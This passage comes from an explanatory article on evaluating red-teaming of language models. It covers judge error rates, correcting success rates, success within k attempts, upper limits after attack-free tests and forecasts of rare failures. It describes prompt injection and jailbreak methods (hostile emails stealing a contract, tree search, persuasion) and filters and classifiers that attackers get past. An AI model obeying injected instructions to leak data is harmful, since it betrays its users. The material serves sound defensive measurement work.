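The judge reports a success rate of 31.2%, more than fifteen times the true rate, and only 18 of its 312 positives (5.8%) are real. Noumi and colleagues say that the pattern-matching judges supplied with most red-teaming tools have roughly these error rates. They became suspicious when their own tool reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

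When few attacks succeed, the share of positives that are real successes depends far more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase that share only from 5.8% to 6.4%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would increase it to about 65%.

A judge's errors can also cancel out in the overall success rate. With one of the prompts that Wan and colleagues tested, GPT-4o missed 16 successful attacks and counted 16 failed ones as successes, so its rate of 4.6% matched the human figure. That judge would be adequate for estimating the rate on those responses, but a team using it to find flaws to repair would waste a third of its effort on false positives and overlook a third of the successful attacks.

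### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let *t* be the true success rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The observed rate, *o*, is made up of the successes that the judge catches and the failures that it wrongly flags:

*o* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *t*

Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (*s* − *f*) gives:

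*t* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the judge above, this is (31.2% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) credit the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The formula also applies to medical screening.

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), the formula requires a judge that does better than random guessing, which means *s* must be greater than *f*. As *s* gets closer to *f*, the division magnifies every error in the numerator, and according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the uncertainty can grow sharply.

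The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate when successful attacks are rare, because the numerator is then a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the tester assumes a false-positive rate of 30% but the real rate is 28%, the corrected success rate comes out at −1.3%, which is impossible. If the real rate is 33%, the corrected success rate is 6.9%, more than three times the true success rate.

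In practice, testers have to estimate both error rates from attempts that people have labelled. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 16% for the true rate in this example. That range is too wide to support a launch decision, so it would be better to find a judge with fewer false positives.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error in the test as it did on the labelled examples. Lee and colleagues consider this reasonable if the judge and its prompt stay the same, but counts from Wan and colleagues show how the assumption can fail. On Llama-2, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successes and wrongly flagged 6 of 498 failures. Using those error rates to correct the classifier's 1.9% success rate for Llama-3 gives 0.9%, further from the human figure of 5.0%.

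No correction can make a reported rate of zero reliable when the judge misses most successful attacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of agents handling customers' transactions recognised only about a fifth of failure patterns. The paper concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people check independently.

### What each goal needs from a judge

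Before launch, the company should set its judge to flag any attack that may have succeeded, and have people review what it flags. A false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas a missed success could expose 400 mailboxes.

Noumi and colleagues suggest passing the flagged responses to a second automatic judge. In their example, 5% of attacks succeed, and the second judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Adding it raises the share of flagged responses that are real successes from 14% to 57%, provided the two judges make independent errors. Two judges built by prompting the same model differently probably won't. Even with independent errors, the pair catches only 76.5% of successes, compared with 90% for the first judge alone. That loss may be worth accepting when a team is overwhelmed by alerts, but not before launch.

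Someone should also check the attempts the judge rejects. In the table above, the 688 rejected attempts contain only two real successes, so a small random sample would probably miss both. A quicker check is to mix some known successes into the responses the judge sees and find out whether it flags them.

In monitoring, the judge's stability over time matters most. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed every month and the judge's sensitivity stays at 90%, but an update to the judge raises its false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. The reported success rate rises from 2.8% to 3.8%, and the security team starts investigating even though attacks succeed no more often than before. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises using the same criteria and graders for every set of results in a comparison, and recording what changed, why, and what effect it had. The company could keep a fixed set of labelled responses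 and test each new version of the judge on it before deployment.

Those labelled responses should resemble real traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that a correction can go wrong if the judge makes more errors on the riskiest or most widely seen material than on a conveniently chosen sample.

For compliance, the judge has to follow a documented rule that an outsider could apply. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the criterion for harm, the judge's prompt, the model version and the cutoff. NAAIMES adds that people should check a representative sample of automated scores. Its guidance does not cover red teaming, but the advice applies equally well there. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set its rule in advance. To win the main prize, a single jailbreak prompt had to get the model to answer all ten safety questions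 from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion. That discretion is reasonable for a competition but would be hard to defend in certification.

After an incident, the team needs a reproducible demonstration of the attack. OpenAI (2026) sets a similar requirement for outsiders who report that an attacker's text can take over one of its agents. The attack must work at least 50% of the time and lead to a harmful action or a leak of sensitive information. The 50% threshold helps a company sort through many reports, but it is too high for an incident, because even if the email used to steal the contract works only once in 50 tries, the attacker can send 50 emails.

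The person leading the response should keep the original email, the exact version of the assistant and the log entry showing that the contract left the company. The team can then replay the email against the old and repaired versions, record the number of attempts and successes for each, and judge the severity of the breach separately. If the email never works on the old version in these replays, its failure on the repaired one is not evidence that the repair worked.

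## Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

The attack success rate describes a typical attempt, so it is the same for an attacker who sends one email and for one who sends 200. To account for repeated attempts, testers also report success within *k* attempts, the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A scenario is one test situation, with a task, an attacker and the outcome the attacker wants. In one scenario for the office assistant, an employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, and an outsider wants a contract from the same mailbox.

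### The formula for independent attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that no attempt affects another. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once:

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

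For an email that works on average once in 50 tries, *p* is 2%. The formula gives an 18% chance of at least one success within 10 attempts, 64% within 50 and 98% within 200. The chance of success therefore rises quickly with repeated attempts, although an attacker who tries 50 times still has more than a one-in-three chance of failing every time.

### Where the formula fails

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, planted hostile instructions for the model to find while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. When Shade had 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios.

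With *p* at 17.8%, the formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. But all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios, so some must be much harder than others. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. If three scenarios were impossible for this attacker, the other 11 would need an average success rate of 22.7% per attempt to produce the overall 17.8%.

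When scenarios vary in difficulty, the chance of success within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the scenarios, each with its own *p*. Putting the average *p* into the formula instead gives a higher answer, because the formula's curve flattens as *p* rises. For example, suppose attacks work 20% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average *p* is 10%, for which the formula gives a 65% chance of success within ten attempts. The correct figure is 45%, and it can't exceed 50% however many attempts the attacker makes.

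An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. On Opus 4.6, differences between scenarios clearly outweighed any learning.

The measured benefit of a safeguard also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Anthropic repeated the test with classifiers that detect likely injections and warn the model. The success rate for a single attempt fell by nearly half, from 17.8% to 9.7%. The success rate within 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, or from 11 of the 14 scenarios to eight. A supplier that advertised only the single-attempt improvement would be telling the truth but could mislead a customer whose attackers will make 200 attempts. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because Shade had been optimised against Claude, the scenarios were simple and the model could always find the planted text.

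In coding environments, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6, with or without safeguards, even with 200 attempts. That result does not predict how the model behaves when it operates a graphical interface, and it may not last. In July, Shade succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against a later model, Opus 4.8, with thinking on and no extra safeguards.

### Static test sets and adaptive attacks

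A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks. In an adaptive attack, a person or program revises the attack based on how the system responds. Static sets suit regression tests, where a team repeats earlier cases to check whether a change has caused a new failure or brought back an old one. But a good score on known attacks is weak evidence that the system will resist new ones.

A test result can depend heavily on the attacker. In an earlier version of the computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood every attack. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to obtain a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

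Researchers had already given similar warnings. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, reported that new attacks written for an agent hijacked it much more often than attacks from an existing benchmark. In October 2025 *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, reported that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Developers were slow to publish results for persistent attackers. In February 2026 VentureBeat found that neither OpenAI nor Google had shown how success rates changed with repeated attempts against their models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Promptfoo, an outside firm, tested GPT-5.2 and found that the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations of several turns, which suggests that the omission mattered. OpenAI has since reported some results for several attack budgets, including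 in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later helped build a benchmark of indirect prompt injections with several developers, its British counterpart and Gray Swan. Anthropic adopted it in place of an older benchmark on which Claude models had near-perfect scores. The attacks come from public competitions, and Gray Swan selects the ones that work on many models. This makes the benchmark more demanding than a list of old attacks, but it is still static. Models that were attacked in the competitions are also at a disadvantage, because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparisons.

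Some tests fall between static and adaptive. For coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios it will use in the test, then runs it unchanged against new models. Shade has therefore had more practice on the scenarios than a real attacker would, but none against the newest model. Anthropic's browser test is closer to static, because it uses attacks that testers first developed against Opus 4.7. A report that calls its attacker adaptive should therefore name the system the attacker adapted to.

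### Three Claude models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests covering subjects from fraud to child safety. Models without safety training wrote the attacks. Five judge models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted those that at least four judges confirmed.

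Static methods, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a standard template, succeeded in only 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 against Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco did not run them against Fable 5.1.

All three models faced two other methods in full. The first was a tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a request, scores the replies and develops the most promising ones. The second was persuasion, which rewords the request once, using techniques people use to persuade each other. It gets no feedback from the target, so it isn't adaptive.

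| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, answered requests only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered requests only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst overall, mainly because it was vulnerable to persuasion. A single reworded request worked against it almost as often as a search that adapted to its replies. A team that assumed the newest version was the safest would have been wrong, and might not have noticed if it tested only with old templates.

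Fable 5 led under tree search because it answered fewer of the adversarial requests. It answered 56.1%, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered requests, the tree search did about equally well against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Declining to answer still protects the system's owner, but a model that scores well by declining more requests may also turn away more legitimate ones.

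The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is less certain. If a response counts as harmful when only one or two of the five judges say so, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 remains the most resistant under every rule. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have inflated its rates, and considers the direction of the difference between the two Fable models more reliable than its size. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests, where tree-search attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time, down from 10.2%.

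These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's rates per attempt because Franco counts a whole tree search, which sends the model many prompts, as one attempt. More than half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, which suggests that further steps add little. But each search had at most three steps, so the study can't show what an attacker would achieve with 200.

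### Results for more recent models

The results for Claude Opus 5 show how much a rate can change while the model's name stays the same. The figures below come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, and its later card for Fable 5.1. In every test, the model ran with thinking on and no prompt injection filter, and Shade had 200 attempts per scenario.

| Test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
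|---|---|---|
| Coding, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, repeated for the later card | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, repeated for the later card | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |

In the July computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Given the average success rate of 0.54%, the formula predicts that attacks would succeed in 66% of scenarios within 200 attempts, but they succeeded in only 7%. Fixing that one scenario would have prevented every observed success, whereas 15 successes spread across 14 scenarios would have suggested a more general weakness.

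The coding rate rose between the July test and the repeat, probably because other models had started to answer some of the requests. In Anthropic's products, a filter that detects a risky cybersecurity request can pass it to an older model, and Anthropic included this fallback in the repeat. Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 that received a valid response. Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, scored almost exactly the same in both tests, so a change in the attacker is a less likely explanation.

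Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, depended even more on the fallback. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of coding attempts and in 38 of 40 scenarios. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all the attacks, because the filter diverted the requests that looked most dangerous. Which model let the attack through matters little to the owner of an office assistant, since an attacker who reaches the weaker model can do just as much damage. In the computer-use test, where fallbacks were rarer, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

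A filter that inspects incoming content for injections cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts. The attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The filter would have blocked most attacks from someone who tried once, but at best delayed someone who could try 200 times. Anthropic says this attacker had a far greater advantage than a real one would, because it practised on the test scenarios.

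Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections allows a rough comparison between companies. In its edition of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, Anthropic reports the following chances of success:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another company in this comparison was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% also within 15 attempts, comes from a Gray Swan collection of almost the same size, so Astra probably ranks near Gemini 3.7 Flash. The results don't support an exact ranking, because the Claude models ran with their usual blocking filters and fallbacks, and other companies' public services may or may not have had extra safeguards.

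The rate also depends on the edition of the benchmark. On the previous edition, which had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, Anthropic measured a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, less than half the 4.8% it measured on the later edition. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the previous edition was 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15. The formula would have predicted 38% for 15, so difficulty varied on that edition as well.

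*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security firm PromptArmor, gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and includes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newer models. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark that has successfully attacked Carbon. If that is right, a perfect score for Carbon on another benchmark may reflect weak attacks as much as a strong model.

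### Choosing the number of attempts

The choice of *k* should depend on how many times the assumed attacker can try before running out of money, patience or opportunity. An outsider can attack the office assistant by email, which costs almost nothing. One message sent to all 400 employees gives the attacker up to 400 attempts in a morning. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, which is GPT-6 Astra's rate in OpenAI's own test of indirect injections, the chance of at least one success would be 57% according to the formula. The true chance is probably lower, because sending one message 400 times is similar to repeating one scenario, and many messages would never work on anybody's assistant.

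Anthropic argues that real attackers don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points favour a smaller *k*, but a company should check that they apply. An alarm limits the attacker to ten attempts only if it goes off by the tenth and somebody then blocks the sender. Until the company has tested this, it should assume that the attacker can continue.

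How much the attacker learns from a failed attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. An employee who attacks the assistant through the chat window sees every reply and can use it to reword the next request. An outsider who attacks by email normally hears nothing unless the attack works, but can rent the same model from the supplier and practise on it privately. A realistic test would give this outsider extensive practice on a copy of the model, without the company's filters or documents, and then a few attempts on the full system.

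Hours of expert effort can measure a human attacker's budget better than the number of prompts. An automated attacker's budget should include computing time and practice as well as the final attempts, because a program that has trained for a month may need only one attempt to succeed.

The kind of harm determines which rate matters more. If one stolen contract would be a disaster, the owner needs to know how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the harm is an occasional rude reply, the rate per attempt is more useful, because multiplying it by the expected number of attempts gives the expected number of rude replies.

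The best choice of model can also depend on *k*. In Anthropic's February computer-use test, without extended thinking or safeguards, 19.0% of single attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 and 35.4% against Opus 4.5. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 92.9% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 85.7% against Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's large advantage against a single attempt had disappeared, but the remaining difference is one scenario out of 14, which is too small to show that Opus 4.5 is safer.

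It therefore makes sense to report success rates for several values of *k*, and one set of runs can supply them all if the attempts are interchangeable. Suppose two of 20 attempts in a scenario succeeded. The chance that a random selection of five includes neither success is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55.3%, so the estimated chance of success within five attempts is 44.7%. Testers can repeat the calculation for every scenario and average the results. This method doesn't work for an adaptive attacker, whose fifth attempt depends on the first four. Nor can any calculation give the success rate within 200 attempts from a test that stopped at 20.

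Running 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios takes 8,000 runs. A company that can't afford them could make ten attempts in every scenario and reserve the full 200 for those with the worst possible outcomes.

### What a reported rate must include

A success rate needs a stated denominator. In one of its browser tests, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment but counted successes as a share of the attacks that each model encountered. This is fair when models take different routes and some never open the hostile page, but it leaves out cases where the user was safe because the model never found the page. The share of all tasks that end in harm may matter more to users.

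Test settings need the same care. Gray Swan discovered that some tests labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had run with thinking on because the default had changed, and Anthropic published corrected figures. Thinking doesn't always help a model resist attacks. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with extended thinking and 14.8% without it.

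The report should also include the channel through which the attack arrived. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. But *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), by Digital Matters, reports that the model resists hostile web pages better and hostile text that staff paste in themselves less well. An office worker who pastes a client's message into the chat window would be using the channel where the model is weaker.

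For the office assistant, a usable result might read: "An automated attacker, trained on the previous version of the assistant, sent emails to the current version with all filters on. It made 100 attempts in each of 30 scenarios and revised its emails after each failure. The attacker obtained a document in 12 of 3,000 attempts, all in two scenarios. The mail server's log confirmed each success. The supplier's older fallback model had handled nine of the 12 successful attempts." The company can use the details about the two scenarios and the fallback model to decide where to start the repair, which makes them more useful than the average success rate of 0.4%.

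## What a test with no successful attack shows

A tester attacks the office assistant 100 times and never succeeds. The observed success rate is 0%, but an attack that works on average once in 200 tries would also fail all 100 times in 61% of such tests. A report of a clean result therefore needs to include an upper limit, which is the highest true success rate reasonably compatible with that result.

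### The upper limit for zero successes

For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 attempts, 3/*n* is close enough. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the equation becomes *n* × *p* ≈ 3.

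| Clean attempts | 95% upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even a rate that low may not be very reassuring. If the office assistant's true rate were 0.1%, an attacker who sent one email to each of the 400 employees would have a 33% chance of at least one success, assuming independent attempts.

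The 95% means that if the true rate is above the limit, a test of this size will produce at least one success at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this assistant has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what was known about the assistant before the test. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 4,600 attempts with no success.

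One success in 3,000 attempts raises the 95% limit to about 0.16%. Dismissing that success as a fluke and starting again would invalidate the calculation. With a true rate of 0.1%, about one in 20 series of 3,000 attempts would have no successes. A team that kept restarting without fixing anything would have about an even chance of getting such a result within 14 series.

The limit covers only the successes that the judge detects. If the judge detects a fifth of them, the tester has to multiply the limit by five, so 3,000 attempts with no detected success support a limit of 0.5% after this correction.

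### The auto mode test

A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much the limit depends on what counts as an independent attempt. Claude Code used to ask users to approve many of its actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) announced the new default for most subscribers and gave the results of several tests.

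For one of these tests, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The firm ran each scenario ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible, harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and the results were the same for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

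If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.42%. But ten runs of one scenario share a task and a hostile text, so they tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 trials, with a limit of 4.1%. This higher limit holds however similar the ten runs are, as long as the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks in question. For a scenario with a success rate of *p*, the probability that no attack succeeds in ten runs is (1 − *p*)^10, which is never more than 1 − *p*, the probability for a single run.

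The higher limit is safer to quote. In Anthropic's July computer-use test of Opus 5, all roughly 15 successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios, so repeating the other 13 added little. Combining the three models' results doesn't help either, because the 2,160 attempts still cover only 72 scenarios.

Trajectory Labs could have justified the lower limit by running 720 different scenarios once each, but writing them would have taken much more work. Repeating a scenario helps a tester find attacks that only work some of the time, but it can't replace testing a variety of scenarios.

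The lack of successful attacks is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks rarely succeeded even without it. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

However, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's coding agent, Codex, with full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review switched on. They did so even though Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. A comparison like this is valuable in any test where no attack succeeds, because attacks that have never worked on anything would also give a rate of zero.

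Other tests in the same announcement had worse results. In one, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, though human reviewers caught only 143. In another, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, welcomed the prompt injection result but wanted more independent confirmation, and described one kind of attack that he could not see any version of auto mode stopping.

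On 26 August Rehberger, an outside researcher, published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded in three of five runs in its main form, and in three and four of five runs in two configurations of a variant. Rehberger warned that these 60–80% rates came from small samples and were not a general success rate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%, but even 15% is far above both limits from the commissioned test.

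The two results are consistent because the commissioned test estimated an average over a collection of scenarios, while Rehberger measured one attack he had chosen because it worked. Suppose one in 1,000 of the scenarios Trajectory Labs could have written contained an attack with a 70% success rate. The average rate would be 0.07%, and a random selection of 72 scenarios would miss the attack 93% of the time. Someone who found it could still succeed on most attempts. An upper limit calculated from a sample of attacks therefore does not apply to the best attack a skilled person can find.

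### Good-Turing estimation as a stopping rule

Testers can also ask how much a test has left to find. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma ciphers, devised an estimate for this kind of problem, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The tester sorts results into types and counts the types that have appeared exactly once, *f*₁. After *n* attempts, the estimated chance that the next one will reveal a new type is:

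*f*₁ / *n*

If the attempts are shuffled, the last one reveals a new type only if no other attempt in the sample has that type. The share of attempts with a unique type is therefore a good estimate of how often one more attempt will reveal a new type.

If 12 of 1,000 attacks on the office assistant succeed, the team might sort the successes into one type of failure that occurred seven times, one that occurred twice and three that occurred once each. The estimated chance that the next attack reveals a new type of failure is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The team can stop testing when this estimate falls below a level it chose in advance.

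Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, uses formulas from ecology that also estimate what further testing would achieve. Ecologists use them to estimate how many species they have missed when sampling insects in a rainforest. If *f*₁ types have appeared exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the estimated number of undiscovered types is *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂). For the office assistant this is 9/2, or 4.5. Another 1,000 attacks should reveal about two of them and reduce the chance of a discovery on the next attempt to about 0.15%. These counts are too small for precise planning, but they would give the team a reason to continue.

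After a clean test there are no failures to sort, so *f*₁ is zero and the estimate is a useless 0%. Böhme avoids this by counting every kind of behaviour, harmless or not. In fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, the types might be the parts of the code that each input reaches. A failure not seen before would be a new type, so the chance of any new type is an upper bound on the chance of a failure.

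For the office assistant, a type could be a distinct sequence of tool calls. If 20 sequences each appeared only once in 1,000 clean attempts, the estimated chance of a new sequence is 2%. This is a much looser bound than the 0.3% from the formula for zero successes, but it shows that the attacks are still producing unfamiliar behaviour, which is a good reason to keep testing.

Böhme describes meeting representatives of a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was allowed. Individual researchers decided, mostly from experience. A Good-Turing threshold would at least let somebody else check that decision.

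The estimate is unstable on small samples, and *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a rule based on it alone can stop too early. If ten attacks all produce the same refusal, *f*₁ is zero and the rule would end testing after ten attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a mathematical guarantee whose margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many attempts. For 1,000 attempts at 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin is more than six percentage points. The actual error is often smaller, but an estimate of 0.3% is not a proven limit.

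With large samples, the estimate can instead be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program whose hundredth test reaches an unexplored area and runs about 1,000 new pieces of code at once. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 1,021%. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, a tester using the older estimate would waste about seven times as much testing time before stopping. A team testing the office assistant can avoid the error by assigning each attempt to a single type.

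The estimate also depends on how the team sorts failures into types. If the team treated every differently worded leak as a separate type, each of the 12 failures above could be the only one of its type, and the estimate would rise from 0.3% to 1.2% without any change in the assistant. The team should therefore define the types before the test.

Good-Turing estimation also assumes that later attempts come from the same distribution as earlier ones, which isn't true of an adaptive attack. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested it with a fuzzer that learns from its results, on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and the estimate still performed reasonably well. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) developed new estimators because the chance of finding a particular error grows as such a fuzzer learns. A low estimate from a static set of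 attacks is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker will find later.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A system in wide use may receive millions of requests, far more than any test includes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at that scale from a test in which none occurred. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with the forbidden behaviour. In an ordinary test, which records only whether each request succeeded, a request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks the same as one it always refuses, but its elicitation probability is 0.01% instead of zero.

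A large collection of requests is likely to include one with a higher elicitation probability than any in a small collection. Jones and colleagues found that if *Q* is the highest probability among *N* requests, −ln *Q* falls by roughly the same proportion each time *N* becomes ten times larger. They estimate that proportion from the ten highest probabilities in the test and use it to predict *Q* for larger values of *N*.

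In an invented example for the office assistant, the worst of 100 hostile emails has a 0.01% chance of working, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln *Q* has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a multiplication by 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives:

| Different emails | −ln *Q* | Chance that the worst one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
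| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

A team that had sent each of the 1,000 emails once would almost certainly have seen no successful attack. But according to the forecast, a much larger campaign would probably include an email that works about once in 50 tries.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested Claude models from 2024 with generated requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with measurements. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. However, most of the probabilities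 were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities. Even with the better method, a team that relied on a single forecast would have had about a one-in-three chance of underestimating the risk.

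These experiments mostly measured the probability of one harmful text, which a tester can calculate from the model's probabilities for each token. The company with the office assistant may not have access to those probabilities, and a forbidden action such as forwarding a contract can follow many different texts, so the company would have to run each email repeatedly and count the successes. Jones and colleagues tried this with 10,000 requests, running each at least 100 times, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. But a hundred runs will usually miss a request that succeeds 0.01% of the time, so this approach works only when the most dangerous requests already succeed fairly often.

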